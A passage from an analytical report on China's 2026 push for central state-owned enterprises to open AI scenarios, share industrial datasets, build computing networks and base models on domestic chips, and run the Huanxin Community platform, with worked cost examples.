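On July 9, 2026, SASAC launched a drive called "场景万象", roughly "scenarios of every kind", to get central SOEs to open more of their operations to other firms. The State Council had already told state companies, and central SOEs in particular, in November 2025 to open scenarios in their main business to private companies, small firms and research institutes. The government repeated this in its annual work report for 2026.

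At the launch, SASAC announced ten flagship scenarios:

1. Networks that combine satellite, airborne and ground links
2. A self-reliant AI ecosystem
3. Embodied intelligence in the manufacture of coal-mining machinery
4. Coordination of computing, electricity and carbon emissions
5. Natural gas production, supply, storage and sales
6. The full chain of green power, from generation to storage and use
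7. A Chinese 3D design platform for giant hydropower projects
8. Simulation and design of rail equipment
9. Construction and operation of large Chinese-built cruise ships
10. Standards for smart, green ports

Only the second and third are explicitly about AI or robots, though AI plays a part in others, such as rail simulation. Most are too large for a small supplier to take on whole, so a state company would have to split off smaller tasks. CRRC, for instance, has opened 61 scenarios across research, production, supply, sales and service.

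Zhu reported that the first list of open scenarios would contain about 100 entries. SASAC set up a scenarios section on the Huanxin Community, and companies, universities and research institutes signed letters of intent to develop some of the scenarios together. Yicai reported in *中央企业“场景万象”专项行动启动会召开* (2026) that SASAC told central SOEs to use "industrial communities" as one of the platforms for this work. If the consortium is one of these communities, it has a role in finding partners for open scenarios, but Yicai did not name any.

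The most useful measure for private suppliers may be the fast-track purchasing channels for first-of-a-kind products, which central SOEs had introduced before the drive. These cover the first sets of a new machine, the first batches of a new material and the first versions of new software. Buyers often ask for a record of successful use, which a new product can't have until somebody buys it. A manager at a power company also has good reason to choose a proven supplier, since a failure could cause a blackout and a saving might earn little credit. The channels give that manager permission to take the risk. SASAC has not reported how much central SOEs buy through them or how much of the money goes to private firms.

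Supporters of the drive expect it to help private companies turn research into products. Wen Bin, chief economist at China Minsheng Bank, argued that state capital can use its application scenarios to speed up the commercial use of private firms' technology, combining the state's power to mobilise resources with market innovation. Zhou Lisha, a researcher at the China Enterprise Reform and Development Society, argued that failed experiments will cost others less if state companies provide computing power, models and data as ready-made modules and regulators respond quickly. Central SOEs already offer outside users more than 400 services through 190 platforms for pilot testing, the stage between the laboratory and mass production.

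Both arguments are plausible, especially for industrial AI, where real operating conditions are hard to imitate in a laboratory. But both depend on suppliers being able to gain access, get paid and keep enough of what they create. Coverage of the launch quoted officials, state-company executives and economists but no private supplier, so there is little direct evidence of whether suppliers can do any of these things.

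Access is uncertain because the state company decides which problems to open and to whom. It may prefer its own technology subsidiaries, which the government's January manufacturing policy also supports as suppliers of AI services. Large partners also have an advantage. Baosteel runs its AI on more than 800 Huawei processors and uses Huawei technology throughout, so a smaller supplier would have to make its software work with Huawei's.

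Large companies in China often pay small suppliers late. Since June 2025, national rules have required them to pay small and medium-sized suppliers within 60 days of delivery. If the contract makes payment conditional on an inspection, however, the 60 days start only when the product passes. AI start-ups may therefore wait much longer for payment, because a customer may want to observe a model through months of changing conditions before accepting it, and they have to pay their engineers in the meantime.

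At the launch, SASAC asked central SOEs to "explore" reasonable arrangements for evaluating services, assigning property rights, and sharing results and risks. The wording implies that no common rules existed in July 2026. Deciding who may sell a trained model is especially awkward in steelmaking, because the model's value can come from both the supplier's software and the labels that veteran steelworkers added to the plant's data.

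## Industrial datasets shared by state firms

Baotou Steel could train its converter system because it had the furnace, the recordings and veteran workers to label them. Most AI developers have none of these. High-quality datasets, the consortium's second priority area, would help them, but the data sharing that state firms have reported so far belongs to other programmes. SASAC runs some of it under the "AI+" special action, and the National Data Administration (NDA), which has coordinated China's data policy since 2023, runs much of the rest.

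### Why industrial data are scarce

Developers trained chatbots largely on text from the public internet, but no comparable public collection of turbine vibrations or grid faults exists. Companies keep these records in their own systems, in formats that suit their own equipment, and often treat them as secret because they can reveal costs, customers or weak points in infrastructure. Huang Yuxuan and Ma Shuaiyuan (2026) point out in *新央企成立，有何深意* that equipment records, medical images and traffic counts are hard to assemble because they belong to different owners.

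Pooling data matters most for rare events. If a type of pump fails once in 20 years and a power company has 40 of them, the company sees about two failures a year, too few to train a model. Ten such companies would see about 20 a year, but they can pool their data only if they record failures in the same way. One may log vibration every second and another every hour, and a technician at one plant may write "bearing worn" where a colleague elsewhere writes "part replaced".

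Raw data are plentiful by comparison. China Mobile's Wutong platform alone holds 2,000 petabytes (PB, a million gigabytes each), according to datayuan's *12家央企下场 破冰数据市场发展*. All of China's high-quality datasets together totalled just over 1,815 PB in August 2026, according to IT之家's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026). A phone operator's records are of little use in steelmaking, but the comparison suggests how much more data companies store than they prepare for AI.

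Preparing data is expensive, and many organizations do not know which datasets they need, how to build them or how to judge their quality, according to *人工智能高质量数据集建设指南* (2025), a guide by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Tsinghua University. Pan Feng, an official in Anhui province's industry department, argued in *"三二一"路径推动高质量数据集建设* (2026) that no single party could do all the work, from collection to use. Pan was writing about a programme that the industry ministry had just launched, which includes another kind of grouping, "data cooperation consortia" for individual industries.

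### What counts as high quality

The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), a draft from April, defines a high-quality industrial dataset as one that has been collected and processed, can be used directly to train AI, and improves the performance of the resulting models or machines.

The draft also lists four standards: complete structure, varied content, accurate labels and suitability for the model. A label is the answer a model should learn to give, such as "oil leak" for a photograph of a pipe. Datasets also need documentation, because an outsider can't use a column of numbers without knowing which sensor produced them and what units they are in. The draft calls for national standards on formats and labelling, and for data whose origin users can trace.

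Testing the last condition in the definition, that a dataset improves performance, requires a trained model, so the NDA wants evaluators to combine checks on the data with feedback from models. A dataset can meet the condition for one task but not for another. Beijing's economy and information technology bureau gives specific requirements in its list of wanted datasets, *高质量数据集需求清单*. An AI model for telecoms equipment rooms, for instance, needs video of the room, close-ups of warning lights and loose cables, maintenance records and the sound of electrical faults. For some robot data, the list limits the timing error between sensors to 16 milliseconds.

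State companies started building datasets before these standards were settled. In June 2025, participants at a meeting on central SOEs' datasets discussed uneven quality and the lack of common standards, according to gmt8press' *High-quality dataset construction and standardization symposium for central enterprises held in Beijing* (2025). Three months later, the China Academy of Industrial Internet reported in *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (2025) that there was still no clear definition of a high-quality industrial dataset. Companies may therefore have used different definitions when they counted such datasets in 2025.

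### From a power station to a trained model

The NDA's August 2025 list of 104 model cases is separate from the batches of industry datasets that SASAC publishes. The NDA list includes a dataset on inspection and safety at the power stations of China Huadian, a central SOE, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset* (2025).

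The NDA divides dataset building into four steps: defining the need, governing the data, labelling and testing (People's Daily, *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*, 2026). The example below applies them to power station inspection. Its details are illustrative and do not describe Huadian's own procedure.

1. **Define the need.** Engineers decide what the model must recognise, such as oil leaks, smoke or a worker without a helmet, and how many false alarms the control room can tolerate.
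2. **Collect and govern.** The station gathers images from cameras and inspection rounds. Staff delete duplicates, blur faces, convert the files to one format and link each image to a machine, a time and an operating load.
3. **Label.** An existing model proposes labels and people correct them. An experienced engineer decides the hard cases, such as whether a dark patch is oil or condensation.
4. **Test.** A second engineer rechecks a sample. Developers then train a model on most of the images and try it on images from a station that it has not seen.

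The test has to suit the task. If 50 of 10,000 images show a leak, a labeller who marked every image "no leak" would be right 99.5% of the time. The dataset would meet a 99% accuracy requirement but be worthless for finding leaks, so testers need to check the 50 leaks separately.

If the model works, the station starts using it and sends the model's mistakes back for labelling. The NDA calls this loop a "data flywheel". It also says labelling is moving from simple tags towards recording the steps of an expert's reasoning, so the most valuable contributors may be senior engineers who already have little time to spare.

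### The four data communities

SASAC's main structure for pooling data is four data industrial communities, which cover energy, transport, low-carbon development and finance. Members of the low-carbon community signed a pledge that aims for common frameworks and combined data, and CECEP, which leads the community, promised to work on ways to share data across industries. Representatives of the environment and natural resources ministries and the National Meteorological Center also spoke at the members' meeting. These bodies hold public data that a low-carbon model would need.

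Dai Xi did not name leaders for the communities in September's review. China Shulian Logistics Information is an obvious candidate for transport, though no published account connects it with that community. The company, a central SOE with registered capital of 10 billion yuan, was set up to combine data from roads, railways, waterways, ports and aviation, according to China Daily's *Shanghai's first data tech State-owned enterprise launched* (2024).

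The low-carbon members adopted the principle of "data accessibility without exposure", which suggests that each company keeps its data and lets others use it under controls, rather than handing copies to a central store. CECEP reported no quotas for contributions, no prices and no rules on access for companies outside the group. A private developer would need to know all three before planning a product around the data.

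Dai's total of more than 1,000 datasets for the four communities does not show where the datasets came from. Beijing News used the verb 汇聚 ("bring together"), which could mean that members built the datasets for the communities or listed ones they already had. It is also unclear what counts as one dataset, since a power company could count a year of inspections as one dataset or as twelve monthly ones. The total is separate from the 4,000 datasets on the Huanxin Community, though some datasets may appear in both.

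Whatever the unit, 1,000 is less than 1% of the 126,000 high-quality datasets that the NDA counts nationally. The communities may still be important, because a few good datasets on grid faults could be more useful to an energy company than thousands on other subjects. Dai said that central SOEs had moved from accumulating data to building datasets for particular business tasks.

### Using data without taking a copy

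A trusted data space (可信数据空间) is a system of software and rules that lets one organization use another's data while the owner keeps control of it. Designs vary, but in a typical exchange, a start-up might use a grid company's sensor records to train a model that predicts transformer failures.

The grid company first publishes a description of the records in a catalogue. The operator of the space verifies the start-up's identity, and the grid company and the start-up agree on a purpose, a time limit and a price. The software turns these terms into access rules. The start-up then sends its training program to a secure server that holds the data. The program reads the records there, but the start-up's staff cannot browse or download them. Before the trained model leaves the server, the operator checks that it does not contain the original records. The system logs each use for auditing and billing.

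If several grid companies hold the records, the start-up can use federated learning instead. It sends the model to each company, which trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers. A coordinator then averages these changes into one model.

Neither method is completely safe. A user who obtains the total electricity use of ten factories, and then of nine of them, can find the tenth by subtraction. Models can also memorise parts of their training data. Operators can limit such queries or add small random errors to the results, which makes them somewhat less accurate. Outsiders also can't clean data they can't see, so a trusted data space works best for datasets that the owner has already labelled and documented well, which are in short supply.

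The city of Shanghai, not SASAC, runs a working example in transport. Shanghai's transport commission and data bureau (2026), in *上海市交通物流行业可信数据空间2026年工作要点*, report that 16 of 30 planned data products went live in November 2025. One use is checking the qualifications of outside truck fleets, where a customer needs only the answer, not the underlying files. Shanghai began mostly with public data and is gradually adding company data. This order is sensible, but the early products provide little evidence of whether companies will share commercially sensitive records.

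National links between such systems will take longer. *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, CSET's translation of a policy by three Chinese ministries, describes common identifiers, a shared login, a secure network and a single national catalogue. Construction of the catalogue is due to start in 2027 and finish by 2029.

### The data open month

In November 2025, the NDA chose 12 central SOEs to lead pilots in developing and sharing data, CECEP reported. In August 2026, 14 central and other state-owned companies started what they called China's first "data open month". They offered more than 500 free data resources from more than ten industries, including electricity, pipelines, logistics, cars and farm machinery. They expected these resources to contain over 6 billion records. Trusted data spaces were to provide the secure environment, according to a state television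 report carried in 东方财富网's *覆盖电力、物流等行业 14家央国企将开放超60亿条高价值数据* (2026).

China Southern Power Grid opened more than 100 kinds of data on grid operations, renewable power and equipment for a free trial, after which users who found the data valuable could discuss cooperation. A power producer, for example, might test whether regional demand forecasts help it decide when to start its generators. The trial gets around a common problem in selling data, which is that buyers can't judge the data without seeing it and may no longer need to pay once they have.

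### The national dataset plan

The NDA published the final version of its dataset plan on June 8, 2026, less than two months after the draft. The plan applies to the whole economy, not just to central SOEs. The People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions to Accelerate the Development* (2026) summarises the six areas of work as supply, labelling, quality, use, management and value. The NDA's main target is to have "a range of" datasets that users have validated in real applications by the end of 2028, but it doesn't specify how many.

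The April draft would encourage companies that lead a supply chain to open datasets to the rest of their industry. State companies would also budget for data purchases, to help make paying for data a habit. Companies without cash could trade data for other data or for a model. Evaluators would use common tests with results accepted nationwide, so a supplier would not have to prove the same dataset's quality to every customer.

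The draft also proposes to protect people from liability if they acted diligently. Like the fast-track purchasing channels, this protection would allow managers to take a risk, in this case releasing data that might later leak.

Money is another obstacle. Li Jin, an analyst at the China Enterprise Research Institute, told Zhu Yanran that ownership, pricing, trading and the division of income had been hard to settle. China's data policy separates the right to hold data from the rights to process them and to sell products made from them, so a power company could in principle keep its records and license a developer to use them. The two would still have to agree on a price, which is difficult because the data's value depends on what the developer makes with them.

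In October 2026 the government created the National Data Group, a central SOE whose tasks, according to Xinhua, include supplying datasets to AI developers. Its shareholders include three telecoms operators and the two big grid companies. Sun Yi, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in People's Daily's *新央企如何加快释放数据要素价值* (2026) that the group could reduce the cost of training models by collecting, buying and cleaning data centrally. The group might also take over some of the communities' role, but its relationship to them is not yet clear.

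### Evidence of use

The official figures mostly measure supply. The table combines the August totals with earlier totals from 高 (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, and 朱 (2026), in *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets*. The averages were calculated by simple division.

| Date | High-quality datasets | Total volume | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 100,000 | Over 890 PB | About 9 terabytes |
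| June 2026 | About 120,000 | Over 1,565 PB | About 13 terabytes |
| August 2026 | Over 126,000 | Over 1,815 PB | About 14 terabytes |

The volume of data doubled in eight months, while the number of datasets rose by about a quarter. Companies may have added a lot of material that is useful to developers, or a lot of video, which takes up far more space than text. A power company's most useful data might be its fault log, which could be small enough to fit on a memory stick.

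Record counts are also a weak measure of how useful a dataset is for training. The farm machines of Sinomach, a central SOE, send back more than 1 billion records a day, according to datayuan. At that rate, they would produce the 6 billion records expected from the open month in less than six days. A record can be as small as one position reading from a tractor, and a model may learn little more from a million readings from the same field than from the first thousand.

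There is some evidence that outsiders use state companies' data, though mostly as a service and not for training AI. The pipeline operator PipeChina gives its suppliers and customers information on spare capacity and demand forecasts, and shares safety data with local governments. Seven cities with state-backed labelling projects had supported the development of 260 AI models by the end of 2025, according to 高. That figure at least counts users, but it covers all kinds of data and does not show how well the models worked.

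Free access alone may not lead to much use. Zheng Lei, who heads a digital governance laboratory at Fudan University, told People's Daily that public data in China were often open but hard to use, because of poor quality and incomplete access rules. He was referring to government data, but company data could have the same faults. Dai reported the number of datasets in the four communities but not how many outside firms had trained a model on one. Southern Grid's trial could provide better evidence, because a power producer that tests the data for free and then pays for more has presumably found them useful.

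## Computing power, chips and base models

The consortium's third priority area, "key and core technologies", could include almost anything from bearings to software. In AI, the phrase most obviously covers chips, the data centres that house them and base models, which developers train for general use. China's state telecoms operators buy the chips and run the data centres, and China Telecom and China Mobile also train base models. The consortium did not start this work. China Telecom was training models on thousands of Chinese chips by mid-2025, and the press credits the later work to the companies or to SASAC's "AI+" special action.

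### The operators' computing networks

Telecoms operators already had land, power connections and fibre-optic cable, which are much of what an AI data centre needs. In July 2026 China Telecom had more than 900 data centres with a power capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts, its chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said in a speech published by 紫牛新闻 (*中国电信柯瑞文：星辰共生 智惠伙伴*, 2026). IT之家 reported that by December the company had six clusters of around 10,000 Chinese AI cards each and planned to add gigawatt-sized sites to its 16 sites of about 100 megawatts. China Mobile started building three gigawatt sites in 2026 and plans two more in 2027, which would bring its total to seven, according to *流量生意之外，中国移动开始争夺Token机会* (李, 2026).

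Operators measure computing capacity in EFLOPS, or billion billion calculations per second. China Mobile had 73.8 EFLOPS in October, according to 司库财经's *AI时代的铺路人* (2026), a column on the news site DoNews. That is just under a tenth of the national total of 782 in June. China Telecom's scheduling platform, Xirang (息壤), managed more than 100 in July, but this figure may include machines that other companies own. Such totals are based on chips' theoretical peak performance and don't account for time the chips spend waiting for data.

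### How a platform places a job

A customer of an ordinary cloud service chooses a data centre and rents machines there. Xirang can make that choice for the customer, as can China Mobile's equivalent, the Computing Network Brain (算网大脑). The following example uses invented prices and does not describe either operator's actual method.

A manufacturer in Shanghai wants to retrain an inspection model over the weekend, which will take 1,000 card-hours (one card working for 1,000 hours, or 100 cards for ten). It also wants to run a system that stops a conveyor belt within 20 milliseconds of detecting a fault. Its software for both tasks runs on Huawei's Ascend chips.

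| Site | Free chips | Price per card-hour | Round-trip delay | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Ascend | 12 yuan | 2 ms | Grid, expensive by day |
| Guizhou | Ascend | 8 yuan | 30 ms | Grid, cheap |
| Inner Mongolia | Another Chinese make | 6 yuan | 35 ms | Surplus wind at night |

1. The platform first removes sites whose chips can't run the software. Inner Mongolia drops out.
2. It then checks the delay. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fibre, so a signal to Guizhou, some 1,500 km away, needs at least 15 milliseconds to get there and back, and network equipment adds more. The conveyor job has to stay in Shanghai.
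3. For the retraining job, the delay hardly matters, so the platform compares total cost, including the cost of moving the data. Guizhou is 4,000 yuan cheaper than Shanghai.
4. The platform reserves the cards, sends the job and monitors it. If a machine fails, the job restarts from its last saved copy.

Using Inner Mongolia would save another 2,000 yuan, but only if adapting the software cost less than that. Incompatible chips can therefore leave cheap capacity idle. Both operators are working on the problem. 李 reported that China Mobile's Xinhe (芯合) platform can move mainstream models between more than ten kinds of Chinese chip. Ke listed a harder goal, training one model on several kinds of chip at once. In most training methods, all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones.

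### Selling output by the token

Most companies want answers rather than card-hours, and operators increasingly sell these answers by the token, a small piece of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads or writes. Guizhou Mobile's *贵州移动“词元工厂”日调用量突破百亿* (2026) describes how this China Mobile branch does so with 512 cards in 64 servers. The branch pools its servers, storage and network, and uses management software to assign work and raise alarms. It then loads models, meters each customer's use, and sells the service through a standard software connection, so customers never deal with the chips.

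China Telecom's consumer version works like a phone plan. For 9.9 yuan a month, a customer gets 1,000 "Tianyi tokens", a unit that converts into the tokens of several companies' models at different rates, according to 新华网's *中国电信推出Token经营统一量纲“天翼词元”* (2026). With GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, 1,000 units buy 1.25 million tokens of input or 357,000 tokens of output. A question with 2,000 tokens of background and a 500-token answer would cost:

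- Input: 2,000 ÷ 1,250 = 1.6 units
- Output: 500 ÷ 357 = 1.4 units
- Total: 3 units, or about 0.03 yuan

The monthly package would therefore pay for about 330 such questions. By default, the platform chooses a model for each task, sending simple questions to cheaper ones. Operators also save money by reusing earlier answers. China Telecom's Jiangsu branch claims that reuse, shorter prompts and better routing cut the cost of simple tasks by 30%, according to 中华网's *江苏电信发布智云TokenHub一站式融合Token服务平台* (2026). But the branch found that cheap models can end up costing companies more, because staff have to keep correcting them.

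China Telecom handled more than 120 trillion tokens in October, 15 times as many as at the start of the year. Much of this probably came from its own AI agent, TeleAgent, which has over 3 million users and uses more than 3 trillion tokens a day, according to DoNews' *中国电信柯瑞文：智云筑基 智惠新程* (2026). At that rate, TeleAgent would use over 90 trillion tokens a month. Its users average about a million tokens a day each, whereas a Guizhou Mobile engineer put an ordinary person's use at about 2 million a month. Agents use so many tokens because they call a model repeatedly during a task, so token counts are a poor measure of how many people an operator serves or how much they value the service.

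China Mobile set up a token office at group level in June, its third reorganisation of AI work in half a year, according to 财新网's *中国移动设立集团级Token办公室 推进算力商业化* (2026). The token business is still immature, and 李 found no settled way to price tokens or divide the income among chip owners, model developers and the companies that sell the service.

### Xingchen and Jiutian

China Telecom's base models are called Xingchen (星辰), and it has released some of them openly under the name TeleChat. China Mobile's are called Jiutian (九天), which Science and Technology Daily misspelled as "Jiutai" in an English report.

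The state company that develops Xingchen moved from American to Chinese chips. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a switch from 640 Nvidia A100s to a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascend chips in Shanghai. The later *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The newest model, Xing4.1-Preview, came out in December 2026.

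| Model | Parameters | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|
| First TeleChat | Not given | 640 Nvidia A100s |
| TeleChat2 family, 2025 | Up to 115 billion | Up to 8,000 Ascend chips |
| TeleChat3-MoE, December 2025 | 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.1 trillion | Up to 8,192 Ascend chips |
| Xing4.1-Preview, December 2026 | 285 billion | A cluster of about 10,000 Ascend 910C cards |

Xing4.1-Preview is a quarter the size of the largest TeleChat3 model. It is also a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Each token uses about 17 billion parameters, or 6% of the total, which makes the model much cheaper to run. China Telecom presumably chose the design because it now sells tokens and runs an agent that consumes trillions of them.

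The model did well on the November leaderboard of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. According to 宁 (2026), in *中国电信的“Token 账本”*, it scored 96.2 on agent tasks, tying for third place, 0.4 points behind the leader. It also came third in coding, with a score of 73.3. The agent result is less informative than it seems, because the best models all score above 96 and the test hardly distinguishes them. The coding test leaves more room for differences, but 宁 did not report the leader's score.

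The models the operators sell provide a more practical comparison with private Chinese models. In June, none of the three operators built its main token packages on its own base model, judging by the product descriptions that IT之家 published. China Telecom's packages used GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, China Mobile's mainly used a model from MiniMax, and China Unicom's used models from all three of these private developers. In November, China Telecom advertised its new unit with GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Customers apparently wanted the private models. Xing4.1-Preview may change that, since its scores are close to the leaders', but it is too new for any evidence from sales.

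Much less information is available about Jiutian. In an account of a China Mobile conference in November, 李 mentioned only a version for phones with Qualcomm chips and gave no size or score.

### From base model to industry model

Dai Xi said in September that Xingchen and Jiutian had led to more than 100 industry models, each for a single sector. CRRC's Zhuolun is one of them. A developer would typically build such a model in four steps:

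1. Choose a base model small enough to run on the customer's machines.
2. Continue its training on the industry's manuals, standards and records, so that it learns the vocabulary.
3. Train it on examples of good work, such as a fault report paired with an experienced engineer's diagnosis.
4. Connect it to the company's databases and software, and test it on cases it has not seen.

The second and third steps need far less computing power than training a base model, but they depend on the industry's own data. The base model's quality may therefore matter less here than on a general leaderboard. A slightly weaker model with ten years of fault reports could easily beat a stronger one without them.

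Dai's figure of 100 models may include industry models that companies adapted from DeepSeek or another private base, as well as those built on Xingchen and Jiutian. Chen's report used the verb 带动 ("to spur" or "to bring along"), which would cover both. Dai did not break the total down or report how many of the models are in daily use.

### Coordinating computing with electricity

AI data centres use a lot of power, and operators can keep its cost down in three ways.

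Guizhou, a mountainous province in the south-west, has a cool climate, so data centres there spend less on cooling. By the end of July the province had 50 data centres in operation or under construction, with 176 EFLOPS of computing capacity, according to Guizhou Daily's *贵州：构建“算力-词元-应用”协同生态* (2026). China Mobile also uses cheap power in the west to serve manufacturers in the east.

A wind or solar plant can supply a data centre over its own cable, known as a direct line. This avoids some grid charges and gives the plant a steady customer. The data centre still needs the grid, or a lot of batteries, when the plant's output drops. Dai said SASAC would bring more of these projects into operation by 2030.

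A training job can pause at six in the evening, when power is expensive, and resume from a saved copy at midnight, but a chatbot can't delay its work this way because its users want answers at once.

According to 陈, Dai said a system for coordinating electricity, carbon and computing had cut the power cost of computing by up to 30%. Dai did not explain the method, name the sites or give the starting price.

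Assume a data centre that draws 100 MW around the clock, or 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Power costs 0.90 yuan per kilowatt-hour for eight peak hours, 0.60 for eight normal hours and 0.30 for eight off-peak hours. The daily bill is 1.44 million yuan. The operator then takes three measures:

| Measure | Amount per day | Saving per kWh | Daily saving | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay work from peak to off-peak hours | 200 MWh | 0.60 yuan | 120,000 yuan | 8.3% |
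| Replace peak power with direct wind and solar at 0.35 yuan | 300 MWh | 0.55 yuan | 165,000 yuan | 11.5% |
| Replace normal-hours power with direct wind and solar at 0.35 yuan | 300 MWh | 0.25 yuan | 75,000 yuan | 5.2% |
| Send normal-hours work to a western site at 0.30 yuan | 240 MWh | 0.30 yuan | 72,000 yuan | 5.0% |
| Total | | | 432,000 yuan | 30% |

A 30% saving is therefore possible, but only with all the measures combined, and more than half of it comes from the direct line. If backup from the grid added 0.15 yuan to each kilowatt-hour of direct power, the total saving would fall to about 24%. A site that could only shift its load to other times would save 8%.

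Shifting load also requires spare chips. To do the delayed work at night, this data centre would have to run at 125 MW for eight hours. Suppose a card, with its share of cooling, draws one kilowatt and costs 100,000 yuan. The extra 25 MW would then require 25,000 more cards. These would cost 2.5 billion yuan, or 500 million a year over five years, and save 44 million a year in electricity. An operator would therefore shift load only if it already had cards sitting idle at night.

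On the same assumptions, the cards in the whole data centre cost 2 billion yuan a year and its electricity about 530 million. Cutting the electricity bill by 30% would reduce the combined cost by about 6%. Guizhou Mobile says its cost per token is more than 20% below the industry average, and attributes this to routing and caching as well as to the climate. If its costs are similar to those in the example, most of the saving must come from routing and caching.

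### The chip shortage in late 2026

Chips are the larger expense and are also hard to get. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though not consistently. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, and three months later it allowed them again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later permitted sales of the more powerful H200, as long as the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that on November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China.

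A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced a rule against a common way of avoiding the restrictions. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. Those data centres now need a US licence to provide Chinese customers with significant computing power. They have until February 17, 2027 to get one or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026).

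An analyst at Hutong Research estimated in Kok, Yew and Ng's *Jensen Huang is back* (2026) that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Tencent's president said the rule could delay a future model and "sets everyone back in China". China Telecom, which trains Xingchen in China on Chinese chips, is less exposed.

Part of the shortage is Beijing's own choice. The government has urged companies to buy Chinese chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, Kok and colleagues reported. These would have been a large addition, since the Institute for Progress, a US think-tank, estimated that all the computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad at the end of 2026 was equivalent to about a million H100s, a chip with similar processing speed. The government is also drafting a plan for a national network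 of AI data centres that would get at least 80% of its technology from domestic suppliers, according to *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* (Tomás, 2026).

Chinese suppliers, including Huawei (the largest), Cambricon, MetaX and Moore Threads, can't yet fill the gap. Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) that the chip had sold out by late August. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Chinese chipmakers also raised prices by up to 50% in two months as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026).

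Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But domestic chips could reach a high share without meeting demand. Nvidia had 55% of the market in 2025. If it had left and nobody else had produced more, Chinese companies would have had almost all of a market less than half the size.

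State operators are important customers in this market because they order in bulk. In November China Telecom invited bids for an estimated 5,248 AI servers, according to Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026). If each server holds eight cards, as Guizhou Mobile's do, that is about 42,000 cards. Such orders give chipmakers a reason to expand, but while factories are at full capacity, the orders also take cards that private developers might have used. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals. Renting from a state operator might suit them better, since its own models are not its main business.

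### The case for self-reliance and its costs

The official argument is partly about security of supply. Ke sums up China Telecom's policy as "domestic chips train domestic models" (国芯训国模). American policy on the H20 changed twice within months, which makes it hard to plan a data centre that will take years to build and pay for. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued in Washington for sales to China. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said Huang's brief departure showed that China can't depend on the goodwill of individual American business leaders.

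In Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026), Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences made an economic argument for self-reliant data centres, saying they would help China's hardware and software industries develop and make AI cheaper to adopt. Chen Weiliang, the chairman of MetaX, told 宁 that the company's C600 chips now produce as much for the money as leading foreign ones, or slightly more. Chen has a commercial interest in the comparison, which was about running models, generally a less demanding task than training them.

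The training of TeleChat3 is the clearest example of how difficult it is to move AI software to Ascend chips. Most AI software was developed for Nvidia's chips and programming tools, so moving it means replacing or adapting many small routines, each of which may round numbers slightly differently or follow a slightly different rule. Before one large training run, Liu and colleagues found that the same model learned differently on two kinds of hardware. The first predictions matched, so the error had to come later. By comparing the two systems' internal numbers, the team traced it to an inconsistency in how the software applied weight decay, a routine step that keeps parameters from growing too large. If they had missed it, they could have wasted weeks of training on thousands of chips.

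Ascend chips slow down to save power when they seem idle, and TeleChat3's training involved so many very short calculations that the chips slowed down in the middle of the work. Changing the firmware, the software built into the chip, raised output by 25% to 30% on jobs with 4,096 chips. For each combination of model and cluster, experts needed about seven days to find a good way to divide the model among the chips, until the team wrote a tool that did it in half a day. Developers using Nvidia's chips also have to divide up their models, but they can draw on many more people who have done it before.

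Many of the report's authors work for Huawei, which probably explains how the team could change the firmware. A start-up with a few hundred cards is unlikely to get that kind of help. Huawei wants its chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). MetaX says it had Xing4.1-Preview working on its hardware on the day of release. Until such support is routine, smaller companies can use Chinese chips without programming them by buying tokens from an operator.

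## The Huanxin Community open-source platform

The Huanxin Community (焕新社区) lets developers use Chinese AI cards free of charge, which gives companies that can't buy the cards an alternative to paying for tokens. It also offers models and datasets. SASAC launched it in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, more than six months before Xinhua reported on the consortium. SASAC oversees the platform, China Mobile leads its construction, and China's three big telecoms operators supply the cards.

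### What users can get

Companies of any size, universities, research institutes and individual developers can use the platform, China Daily reported at the launch. Li Zhen of SASAC said central SOEs should open their AI services to outsiders while keeping information secure, according to Science and Technology Daily. The security requirement presumably limits what state companies upload.

For example, a small company that wants to detect cracks in rails might find a vision model and some labelled railway images on the platform, adapt the model on the free cards, and deploy it with the platform's software tools.

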